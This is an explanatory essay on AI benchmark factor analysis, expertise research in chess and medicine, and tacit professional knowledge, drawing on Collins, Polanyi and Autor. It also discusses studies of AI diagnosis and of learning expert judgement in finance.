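| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% | No second factor by the usual test |

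Burnell and colleagues' result is less of an exception than it looks. Kearns points out that their comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, so a more general factor could underlie all three. The number of factors also depends on the rule for when to stop adding them, and Zhu mentions a study that used a looser rule and found eight.

Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine 39 benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also fits a curve to each benchmark that gives the expected score for a model with any index value. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that this method places model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale. The method resembles how exam boards compare candidates who sat different exams.

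The first component accounts for only about half of the variation in Epoch AI's data, perhaps because the benchmarks are more varied, including video, games and computer use as well as exam questions. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores.

The second component in Epoch AI's analysis is high for models that are good at computer tasks and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The component is barely distinguishable from noise, but if it is real, a hospital that wants help with scans and a company that wants an office assistant would look for models at opposite ends of it.

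Zhu found weak evidence of a separate dimension for work. When Zhu set the number of factors to three and adjusted for release date, all four work benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same factor. But the usual test supported only one factor, and the work benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other. The results show little sign of a working skill that general models lack, at least in the kinds of work these benchmarks imitate.

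The other benchmarks predict most of the variation in Zhu's work benchmarks. In the studies of people, the newer estimates are that ability explains 5% to 10% of the variation in supervisors' ratings. Comparing these figures would be unfair because a supervisor judges months of work with colleagues and clients, while a work benchmark is another test. The models in the table also differ from one another far more than the employees of one firm do.

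### Models of the same generation

As the release dates in Zhu's data suggested, scores may rise together simply because newer models get more training in everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* notes that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly for this reason. One such benchmark includes models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

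This is the reverse of range restriction, the problem personnel researchers face when their workers are too similar. Benchmark researchers should worry that wide differences in capability among their models raise the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 across all models, and that models released in one season vary half as much in capability. The same formula, with U at 0.5, gives a correlation of 0.54 within the season. With 12 such benchmarks, the narrower range alone would reduce the first component's share from 81% to about 58%.

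To remove the trend over time, researchers estimate the score to expect on each benchmark from a model's release date, then analyse how far each model is above or below it. In Krakauer's data, this adjustment reduced the first component's share of the variation from 90% to 77%, but models that were good for their date at one task still tended to be good for their date at the others. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The true change could be anything from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, but only one factor passed the usual test after the adjustment.

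Adjusting for release date may remove too much, because newer models may really be better at reasoning, and that improvement disappears along with the trend. It may also remove too little. Developers release small models at the same time as large ones, and the small ones are worse at nearly everything, so a common factor that survives the adjustment may just reflect size. Kearns adjusted for size instead, and according to Zhu the average correlation between benchmarks fell substantially, from 0.64 to 0.48, though the benchmarks still had a lot in common. Among the 58 models in Zhu's data with known training computation, adjusting for computation as well as date did not weaken the general factor any further.

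Krakauer also looked at separate periods, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The first component explained 79% of the variance up to February 2023, 92% in the following year, 80% in mid-2024 and 64% after that. Krakauer suggests that models became more specialised once developers began training some of them to reason at length. But the 64% comes from only four models, and even random scores for so few models would often produce a first component that explains more than half. The 79% comes from three models, which makes a share below half impossible.

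The middle two periods are more informative, with seven or eight models each, and suggest that a strong general factor exists within a single year. But the 2023 group includes both Llama 2 and GPT-4, which were far apart in overall capability.

Nobody seems to have done the most useful version of this analysis, which would compare leading models released around the same time on work from many professions. There may be too few such models for reliable statistics. The uneven ranking of models on Harvey's legal tasks suggests that the general factor would be weaker in such a comparison.

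### What the factor means in people and in models

If a mixed group of lawyers and doctors took both the bar exam and the medical licensing exam, their scores on the two would probably correlate negatively, because each group has studied for only one of them. Among AI models the scores would correlate positively, because developers train every model for both. This difference reflects how much each can be taught more than how the models think. A person has time to learn one profession, maybe two, while a company with enough money can teach a model all of them.

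Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, so improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, they have many unrelated abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic focused on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics. It says developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence.

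The medically trained model's partial gains in law and finance suggest that performance depends on both general ability and training for each profession. The gains were too large for a purely contingent explanation, in which only training for each profession matters, and too small for a purely deep one, in which only general ability matters. Someone who forecasts professional automation from a general index needs to know which explanation is closer to the truth, because if it is the contingent one, a profession that nobody pays to train models for could fall behind.

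There are other reasons not to treat the two factors as the same. Krakauer points out that psychologists draw their subjects from a natural population, whereas developers design each model to improve on the last one. Models from different companies learn from much of the same internet text. Developers also train for the benchmarks they know their customers read about.

Even in people, GMA may not cause better performance. Some psychologists think it is a real property of the brain, such as the speed at which it processes information. Others think that each test draws on many small abilities and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. If so, GMA is a useful summary, like a price index, but doesn't make anyone better at anything. The studies of job performance can't settle this, since a summary could predict ratings just as well as a cause could.

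For models, the factor may also reflect knowledge more than reasoning. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac concluded that the language models they studied showed achievement rather than intelligence, with little evidence that they could solve unfamiliar problems. Models have since improved enormously at such problems, so this conclusion may be out of date. But knowledge and reasoning are still hard to tell apart, because developers increase both with every release. A strong first factor is therefore good evidence that general capability and domain knowledge together account for most benchmark performance, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

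Factor analysis can only find abilities that the tests measure, so it provides much weaker evidence about tacit and institutional knowledge. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and that AI may need a different set. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) reports that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single scale of difficulty fits both. If professional work contains many such tasks, people may do them without thinking, and benchmark designers may have overlooked them.

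## What do human experts have that novices lack?

Most research on expertise compares people within one field, such as chess masters with beginners or senior doctors with students. The experts in these studies usually reason in much the same way as the novices but know more, and much of that knowledge consists of patterns and cases they have met before. A model trained on a huge number of cases may therefore have some of this advantage.

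### Chess

Chess masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but they consider better ones. To find out why, Chase and Simon studied what players see (*Perception in Chess*, 1973). They showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds, then asked each to rebuild it from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

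Chase and Simon proposed that the master remembered more because he saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, and not simply because he had a better memory. Short-term memory holds only about five items, but five chunks of four or five pieces each are enough to fill most of a board. The players' timing fitted this idea, since they put down several related pieces in quick succession, then paused for two seconds or more before the next group.

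The 1973 study tested only three players, yet textbooks repeated its result about random boards for decades. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled more pieces from random boards than the weakest in all but the 1973 study. The advantage was small. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about one more piece from a random board and five more from a real one. In games, a gap that size means the stronger player scores about ten of every eleven points. Chunks can explain the small advantage on random boards too, because someone who knows tens of thousands of patterns will find a few of them there by chance.

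### Success on one case and the next

*Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) reviews studies from the 1970s in which researchers at Michigan State and McMaster universities watched doctors and students examine people trained to act as patients. Everyone, from student to expert, thought of a few possible diagnoses within minutes and then looked for evidence for or against them, but the experts' early guesses were better. Success on one case poorly predicted success on another, with correlations typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka described this in their 1978 book *Medical Problem Solving*, and Elstein named it content specificity.

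Many researchers concluded that there is no general skill of clinical reasoning, only knowledge of particular problems. The low correlations don't quite show that. If every pair of cases correlates at r, then two tests with k different cases each will correlate at:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If scores on two single cases correlate at 0.2, scores on two ten-case tests correlate at 0.71, and scores on two 100-case tests at 0.96. A factor common to all the cases could therefore explain only a fifth of the variation in success on one case and still determine nearly all of the ranking on a long exam. Each AI benchmark contains many questions, so the high correlations between benchmarks don't show that models' performance depends less on the specific content than doctors' does.

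Reasoning ability, broad medical knowledge or both could explain what doctors' scores have in common. In *Clinical competence*, Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues (2007) analysed students' final scores from hospital placements in ten disciplines. The correlations were low to moderate, as expected if competence is content-specific, but explaining the scores required a general ability as well as specific knowledge.

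It is also unclear what the specific part of expertise is specific to. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) found that about 80% of the error in a test of clinical decisions came from differences between questions about the same patient, and relatively little from differences between patients. According to *Clinical Reasoning*, an article on how medical schools teach the subject, performance varies a lot even between cases with the same diagnosis, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a doctor either knows a disease or doesn't. Some of this variation may be noise, and Kreiter and Bergus ask in *Case Specificity* whether measurement error explains all of it.

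Attempts to teach reasoning point the same way as Elstein's results. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, report that courses on reasoning processes or cognitive bias had little or no effect on students' diagnoses. Exercises that taught students to tell similar diseases apart worked better. (Henk Schmidt is not the Schmidt who studied hiring.)

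### From mechanisms to illness scripts

Unlike chess masters, experienced doctors often remember fewer details of a case than students do. Schmidt and Els Boshuizen attributed this to a change in how doctors store knowledge. Students first learn chains of causes, such as how an infection produces a fever. As they apply this knowledge to patients, they combine each chain into a single concept, a process called encapsulation. With more experience, those concepts become part of illness scripts, which are mental outlines of a typical patient with a disease. *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry* lists a script's three parts: the conditions that make the disease likely, the fault in the body, and the consequences a doctor can observe.

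Suppose a 28-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with a fever, shaking chills and a cough. He injects heroin, and the doctor hears a heart murmur that earlier doctors hadn't noted.

A good third-year student might work forwards from the needle. A dirty needle can carry bacteria into a vein and on to the right side of the heart, where they can settle on a valve. If they damage the valve, blood leaks backwards and causes a murmur. The body's response to bacteria in the blood would explain the fever and chills, and infected fragments that break off and lodge in the lungs would explain the cough. The student can reach the right diagnosis this way, but may also stop early at pneumonia, which explains the fever and cough but not the murmur.

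An experienced doctor hears "injects drugs, fever, new murmur" and thinks of endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining or valves. The script also includes the next steps, which are to take several blood samples before giving antibiotics, because the drugs can stop the laboratory from growing the bacteria, and to order an ultrasound of the heart. The doctor could still explain the whole causal chain if asked. When Schmidt's team gave students and experts a case of endocarditis with sepsis, the students went through the chain from contaminated syringes to symptoms, while the experts used "sepsis" as a label for much of it.

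Doctors also remember individual patients, which can help or mislead them. Norman describes an experiment in which trainee doctors read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Some had earlier seen a different heart problem in a patient of the same age, sex and occupation as the test patient. Those details were irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the match cut accuracy from 46% to 23%.

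Much of an illness script is in textbooks, so it counts as domain knowledge (D in the formula). The remembered patients and the sense of which details matter are mostly tacit (T). Experts have more of both, and none of these studies separates the two well.

### When experience produces skill

Psychologists have also found many experienced professionals who do parts of their job poorly. Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein studied people whose intuition works, such as commanders of firefighting crews. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert needs long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn them.

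Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns met both conditions. They could spot babies with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Interviewers later identified the cues the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs seen in infected adults. A model trained on the literature of the time would have had trouble learning these cues.

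Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition, and highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he checked them by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, which gave them the disease.

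They also cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and insurance analysts. But he found poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and people who select staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists because they are good at some of their tasks and bad at others. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable and poor at noticing signs of fraud.

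Simple statistical rules often do better than experts in the weaker fields. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and formulas predicted outcomes such as academic success or violence. The formulas used only part of the clinicians' information and were still more accurate almost every time. A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The mechanical method was better in 63, about equal in 65 and worse in eight.

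Kahneman and Klein think the formulas are more accurate than people mainly because formulas are consistent, while people give different answers to the same case on different days. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Lewis Goldberg, in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a simple formula for each clinician, based on that clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician.

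This is a problem for a broad version of the specialised-expertise view. If a formula with a few variables predicts as well as a psychologist, the psychologist's tacit knowledge doesn't improve that prediction, and an AI system doesn't need it to predict equally well. But predicting an outcome from a file is only a small part of most professional jobs. Someone also has to talk to the patient and decide what belongs in the file.

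### How much does practice explain?

Anders Ericsson argued that experts owe their skill mostly to deliberate practice, meaning exercises designed to correct a particular weakness, done with feedback. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald tested this in a 2014 meta-analysis. Practice explained roughly a quarter of the variation in performance in games and a fifth in music and sport, but only about 5% in education and 1% or less in the professions. Ericsson objected that many of the studies counted activities that were not deliberate practice as he defined it.

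His objection seems strongest for the professions, where few people do anything like a violinist's daily exercises. The hours they report may measure ordinary work experience, which hardly predicts job ratings either. Professional performance is also hard to measure. The 1% figure is good evidence against counting hours, but as with surgeons' tacit skill, it doesn't show that anyone could do the job without practice.

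Experiments are more informative because they change the practice itself. Schmidt and Mamede describe studies in which students who learned to read electrocardiograms from mixed examples did better on new recordings than students who studied one diagnosis at a time. Norman concludes that practice with many examples and feedback may matter more than any particular reasoning strategy.

### Tests of AI on whole and unfamiliar cases

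A language model's training data includes more cases than any doctor could see in a lifetime. If expertise is mainly a large store of cases, the model should do well on written cases in every specialty, including new ones. If expertise also depends on perception and on feedback from one's own decisions, the model should be weaker at interpreting images and physical signs and at choosing what to find out next.

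Models do very well when they get all the information at once. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's medical licensing exam. Three of them did significantly worse on questions with images, as we would expect if expertise depends on perception. The fourth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no significant drop, scoring 96.1% on image questions and 97.6% on the rest, so the weakness looks temporary, at least for exam images.

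High scores could still come from having seen the questions before. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested for this by replacing the right answer in 100 exam questions with "None of the other answers", a little like scattering the chess pieces. Only 68 of the questions were usable after a clinician checked them, so it is hard to alter a question without spoiling it. A model that fails the altered version may be relying on familiar wording, or it may be avoiding an option that is rarely right.

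Cases published after a model's training are a cleaner test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, held out 56 recent cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, most of them published after the models' training data ended. The AI systems did at least as well on these as on older cases. This is evidence against simple memorisation, though the new cases come from the same series as the old ones and are written in the same style.

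### Diagnosis one step at a time

Nori and colleagues also tested what happens when a doctor or model has to ask for the information. They turned 304 of the journal's cases into exercises that begin with two or three sentences about a patient, after which the doctor or model can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A second language model has the full case and reveals only what they request. It makes up a plausible result for any test the published case doesn't include. Twenty-one British and American generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience, tried the 56 recent cases.

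| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 cases) | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 86% | $7,184 |

In Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks for mistakes.

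The comparison with physicians is unfair in several ways. The journal picks cases because they are hard, and generalists would normally refer many of them to a specialist. The physicians couldn't search the internet or ask a colleague. None of the patients was healthy, so the exercise doesn't measure how often a system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. But a gap of almost 60 points is large, and even the best physician, at 41%, did worse than GPT-4o.

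On its own, o3 spent more than two and a half times as much as the physicians. It seems to have made up for poor choices by ordering more tests, which caused no discomfort because the patients were simulated.

*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) studied those choices directly, using cases that GPT-5.5 could solve with full information. After making three requests for information, GPT-5.5 diagnosed 33% of 181 cases correctly. It then read each complete case, without the official diagnosis, and picked the most useful facts. Given three of those facts, a new run of the model diagnosed 74% correctly. After 12 requests, the gap was still 25 percentage points.

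Only 59% of the model's requests produced a new fact. The rest were for facts it already had or facts the case didn't contain. These failed requests explain about a quarter of the gap after three requests. When Ling gave both versions the same number of facts, a gap of 30 points remained, so most of the gap came from requesting the wrong facts.

However, the hindsight version was given information about which tests came back abnormal. Even a perfect doctor would score lower, because nobody at the bedside knows that. We would need doctors' scores on the same cases to know how much of the gap is due to a weakness of the model and how much to ordinary uncertainty.

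Newer models also leave steps out. On the 333 tasks in *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave the right diagnosis 91% of the time but fully completed only 29% of the tasks, which also required asking the necessary questions and taking the necessary clinical actions. The low completion rate is only partly due to all-or-nothing marking, which lowers any system's score, as it did on Harvey's legal tasks. Across 31 models, the average was 74% for diagnosis but only 28% for completing the required actions.

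*DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave four smaller or older models the diagnosis and asked them to recover the evidence behind it. The models asked for pathology results in 74% to 86% of the cases that had them, but for physical examination findings in only 25% to 42%. This fits the idea that models trained on text neglect what doctors see and feel. Favoring pathology may also be sensible, since a biopsy usually supports a known diagnosis better than an examination does.

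Doctors don't always agree on what each new fact means. For *ER-Reason* (2025), emergency physicians scored how the evidence in real cases should change their view of a diagnosis. They gave exactly the same score only 53% of the time, so a model's reasoning may differ from one doctor's but match another's.

### Where the comparison with people fails

General advice about reasoning barely helps medical students, but it helped language models a lot. MAI-DxO's five roles contain almost no medical facts, yet they raised the accuracy of ordinary models by 11 points on average. For o3 the gain was only about three points, but the tests cost 40% less. Human novices and experts follow roughly the same process and differ in knowledge, whereas the models had the knowledge but lacked some of the process. A developer can supply that kind of process in a prompt, which fits the general-capability view.

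Chunks and illness scripts also help people compensate for a small working memory. A model can keep a whole case in its input, so it has less need to compress the case, and we shouldn't assume that it stores diseases the way a doctor does. A model also doesn't have to choose a specialty, so content specificity may matter less for it than for a doctor.

Goldberg's formulas suggest that a model could learn from experts and outperform them if the experts' mistakes are mostly random. Language models don't get all of that benefit because they are less consistent than a formula. The Medprompt paper reports that their answers can change with the order of the options. If the experts all make the same mistake, a model that imitates them will probably learn it too.

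The biggest difference may be in the cases that doctors and models learn from. A doctor sees a patient before anyone knows the diagnosis, and may order a useless test or find out a week later that the first guess was wrong. Most published cases come from writers who already knew the diagnosis and left out the wrong guesses and useless tests. A model that learns from them gets plenty of practice at explaining a diagnosis and much less at deciding what to ask next, which roughly fits Ling's results. Developers could train models on simulated patients, as they already do with legal tasks, but the feedback would be only as good as the simulation.

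## Can tacit professional knowledge be learned from text?

Published medical cases leave out much of what the doctor did to reach the diagnosis, sometimes because nobody bothered to write it down and sometimes because the doctor couldn't have described it. A language model can't read about a skill that nobody has described, but it might still learn the skill from records of what skilled people did.

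### Ryle and Polanyi

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945) that a skill is not a stock of facts. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but may still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another rule about when to use the maxims won't help, since he would have to know how to apply that one too, and so on for ever.

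Ryle thought that people learn to cook, argue or persuade juries before anyone extracts the rules to help beginners. Some philosophers, including Snowdon in the later address *Knowing How and Knowing That*, doubt that knowing how is a separate type of knowledge.

Ryle's argument is a serious problem for a program that only looks up rules. It is less of a problem for a neural network, because training changes how the network responds rather than adding entries to a list of facts. Ryle thought people acquire skills through examples and exercises that a teacher corrects, which is roughly what fine-tuning provides. Still, the ten AI systems in Zhao and colleagues' medical benchmark resembled his chess player, in that they knew the guidelines but were much worse at applying them.

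Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, was more interested in what people can't put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) points out that a cyclist can balance without knowing how, or while believing a completely wrong explanation. We recognise a friend at a glance, but our description of the friend would fit millions of other people. He argues that we rely on many small details while attending to the whole. Someone exploring a cavity with a probe, for example, relies on the pressure on their fingers without noticing it, and feels what is happening at the probe's tip.

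Polanyi put medical diagnosis in the same category. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but a student has to learn at the bedside how to recognise them. The often-quoted line "we can know more than we can tell" comes from his *The Tacit Dimension*.

He thought such knowledge could be passed on through examples. A teacher points at them, and the pupil works out what they have in common, including things the teacher couldn't have said. He also thought the knowledge didn't have to stay tacit, and interviewers did eventually work out which cues the nurses in the newborn unit were using.

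### Collins's three kinds

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Collins distinguishes several things people call "tacit" by what would have to happen before someone could write them down.

*Relational* tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been. The expert may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what a beginner needs to hear. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of a new kind of gas laser. Scientists who built it from circuit diagrams naturally put a heavy component on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the component upside down, just above the laser. This kept one wire short, which was essential, but builders could follow the habit without knowing that. Once physicists understood the reason, anyone could write it down.

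*Somatic* tacit knowledge is in the body, like the cyclist's balance. Collins thinks that scientists could in principle describe it too.

*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by spending time among its members. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can do much of the work, but they can't judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people in the baker's society expect of bread. Collins sees no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit, though he allows that some genius may find one.

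Most skilled work involves all three kinds of tacit knowledge, and they feel the same to a learner because learning any of them requires spending time with someone who has it. The differences matter a lot for AI because a developer can fill a gap in relational knowledge by asking the right question, but that won't work for the other two kinds.

### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

Collins also provided some of the best evidence that people can learn a great deal about a practice through talk alone. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly every conference for physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their equipment, but he could discuss their work over lunch and make reasonable technical judgements about it. He calls fluency in the language of a practice without the ability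 to practise it *interactional expertise*. Collins, Evans and colleagues argue in *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) that peer reviewers and specialist journalists depend on it too.

In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), Collins tested himself against a gravitational-wave physicist. Both answered seven technical questions written by another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists from the field read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't tell which, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

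Collins repeated the test in 2015 with eight new questions, scored out of 32. Four gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers, which were in random order. They gave their colleagues an average of 27 and Collins 25. Three physicists and astronomers from the same department, who worked on other subjects, averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew Collins's work averaged 17.

The samples are tiny, but it is remarkable that a sociologist beat professional physicists on questions about physics. In similar tests, blind people are much better at passing as sighted than sighted people are at passing as blind, because they have spent their lives listening to sighted people talk.

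If people can learn this much from conversation, a language model might learn a lot from text. But Collins passed a test of written answers, a kind of test language models already do well on, and he still couldn't have done the physicists' job. Similarly, a model that talks like a surgeon might give surgeons good advice but be unable to operate well.

His expertise also faded. In 2015 he was sure that the physicists had got one answer wrong, until he found that his own answer, right a decade earlier, was now out of date. He could fix mistakes like that with a short conversation, but he found it much harder to keep up with the people. In the emails about the first detection, he roughly knew 20 of the 45 people writing, so he often couldn't tell how seriously to take a claim. A model has the same problem once its training ends. Retrieval can update its facts, but probably not its sense of whose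 opinion to trust, unless someone has written that down.

### Is the important talk out of reach?

Collins and Thorne argue that language models miss how experts settle new questions, because experts do this mostly by talking in small groups that outsiders can't join. In an earlier study, Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The physicists recognised it as fringe science and didn't study it further. Collins and Thorne list eight reasons for this response and consider nearly all of them tacit.

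Collins and Thorne's list of eight reasons makes their case look weaker than they think. Five of the reasons are that the physicists had never heard of the journal, the author or any similar article by him, that he had achieved little, and that the journal's authors mostly cited one another. A model with a search tool could check most of these. Collins and Thorne reply that physicists wouldn't want to replace their judgement with statistics, and that doing so would also exclude every radical new idea.

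Collins and Thorne also gave 20 models a version of the Monty Hall problem in April 2025. In the original problem, a contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping to win a car. The host then opens another box, which contains a goat, and the contestant is more likely to win the car by switching to the remaining box. Collins and Thorne added that the players were survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models recommended switching. The ten people whose answers were counted all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

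The difference is striking, but the comparison isn't very fair. Several of the 20 models were versions of one another, and Collins and Thorne left out four of the 14 people who replied, two of them for giving no explanation. The models are also old now. Collins and Thorne expect newer ones to get the puzzle right, but say this would only show that people had discussed the puzzle online. By that reasoning, no improvement on a published puzzle could count against their view, so only new, unpublished puzzles could test it.

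In Microsoft's diagnosis study, the AI systems did no worse on medical cases that were mostly too new to be in their training data. The claim that models fail at any new kind of question that people haven't discussed in writing is too strong. A new case is less unfamiliar than a new kind of question, but professionals spend most of their time on new cases.

Collins and Thorne's argument is more convincing for new practices. When a profession changes how it works, the people present learn of the change first, and a model can't learn it until someone writes it down. Collins and Thorne concede that developers can add expert knowledge "by hand". The lawyers whom AI companies pay to write grading criteria are doing roughly that, so the delay may be short in professions where developers spend money.

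*More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts failures into 13 kinds and attributes them mainly to the models' sources of information. By contrast, Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. This doesn't directly contradict Collins, because Budding is writing about structures inside a model that cause and explain its behavior, while Collins is asking whether anyone outside the community can get the knowledge at all.

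### Polanyi's paradox

Economists have used Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge to explain which jobs computers could take over. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) points out that a programmer has to specify every step of a task for an ordinary computer. Computers therefore replaced people in bookkeeping and clerical work, which follow known rules. They did badly at tasks that need judgement or common sense, because people can do these tasks without knowing the rules they follow, which Autor calls Polanyi's paradox.

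He describes two ways around it. One is to simplify the surroundings until the machine doesn't need judgement. In some Amazon warehouses, robots only carry shelves across a flat floor, and people pick up the goods. Professions can do this too, for example when a court publishes its unwritten customs as rules.

The other is machine learning. Suppose an engineer wants a program to recognise chairs. A rule requiring legs and a back excludes some chairs, and a looser rule lets in tables. The engineer can instead supply thousands of labelled pictures, and an algorithm finds which features make the label "chair" more likely. Nobody has to state the rule, and the engineer may never find out what it is.

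In 2014 Autor found the results of machine learning inconsistent, though the technology has improved enormously since. He also reported that some researchers suspected machine learning would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. That is still a reasonable worry about professional work. If an auditor is right about 99 clients but misses a huge fraud at the hundredth, a 99% accuracy rate overstates how well the auditor did.

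### What a surgeon, a negotiator and an auditor leave behind

Machine learning requires examples, so whether a model can learn tacit knowledge depends partly on what traces that knowledge leaves. The table illustrates each of Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge in three professions.

| | Kind | What the practitioner knows | Where it leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Relational | A way of positioning the patient that gives the assistant more room | Video, or notes if someone asks |
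| Surgeon | Somatic | How hard to pull on tissue without tearing it | Movements on video; force only if the instruments measure it |
| Surgeon | Collective | When colleagues would think it reckless to continue | Case reviews and operations that surgeons stopped early |
| Negotiator | Relational | That the other side's lawyer always leaves room in a first offer | Old emails and drafts |
| Negotiator | Somatic | How to keep a steady voice and when to stay silent | Audio and video recordings |
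| Negotiator | Collective | Which offers people in the trade find tough and which insulting | Past offers and the replies to them |
| Auditor | Relational | That last year's trouble was in one warehouse's stock count | Last year's working papers |
| Auditor | Somatic | How to spot an odd entry while scanning a ledger | The entries the auditor chose to check |
| Auditor | Collective | How much doubt should stop an auditor from signing | Past audit opinions and regulators' criticism of them |

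Text is least useful for learning the surgeon's manual skills. Someone could read every surgical report and still not know how hard to pull. The auditor's work is hardly physical, and spotting an odd entry is closer to Polanyi's example of recognising a face. Most of what the negotiator and the auditor know leaves some evidence in documents or recordings, but firms keep nearly all of these private. A general model trained on public text therefore doesn't learn from them, though a model with access to them could.

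Records of past decisions also have gaps. A negotiator's file contains the offer the other side accepted, but not the lower one it would have accepted. An auditor's file lists the entries the auditor checked, but not the fraud in the entries left unchecked. Since auditors are often poor at noticing signs of fraud, a model trained to copy their choices would probably miss the same frauds. It would do better if it also learned which companies were later found to have committed fraud.

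### The Bridgewater experiment

Bridgewater's work with Thinking Machines, mentioned earlier, comes close to measuring how much of their judgement the firm's investors can put into words. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, which Bridgewater researchers wrote in June 2026, describes six routine document-sorting tasks. In three, a model has to decide whether a document is relevant, for example whether a central bank statement signals where interest rates are going. In the other three, it has to separate new content from boilerplate, the standard text that appears in every issue.

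Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they do them. For example, two of the articles mix geopolitics and finance. Investors judged the one about US shares falling after Donald Trump threatened new tariffs on China to be relevant, but not the one about his insistence that Greenland belongs to him.

The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the investors' own. They began by telling versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT only what the task was. Then experts wrote detailed instructions. For instance, they explained that a small company's stock market debut is financial news but too minor for an investor who follows whole economies, so the models should sort articles into three groups instead of two. Software that rewrites prompts automatically didn't improve the results further. Finally, the researchers trained Qwen3-235B, an open model from China, on labelled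 examples.

| | Average accuracy on the six tasks |
|---|---|
| Frontier models, told only the task | about 50% |
| Best frontier model, with experts' instructions | 78.2% |
| Qwen before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen after a standard method of reinforcement learning | 73.5% |
| Qwen after the final training method | 84.7% |

The best frontier model made errors on 21.8% of documents and the trained model on 15.3%. The claim of 29.8% fewer errors is this 6.5-point difference divided by 21.8.

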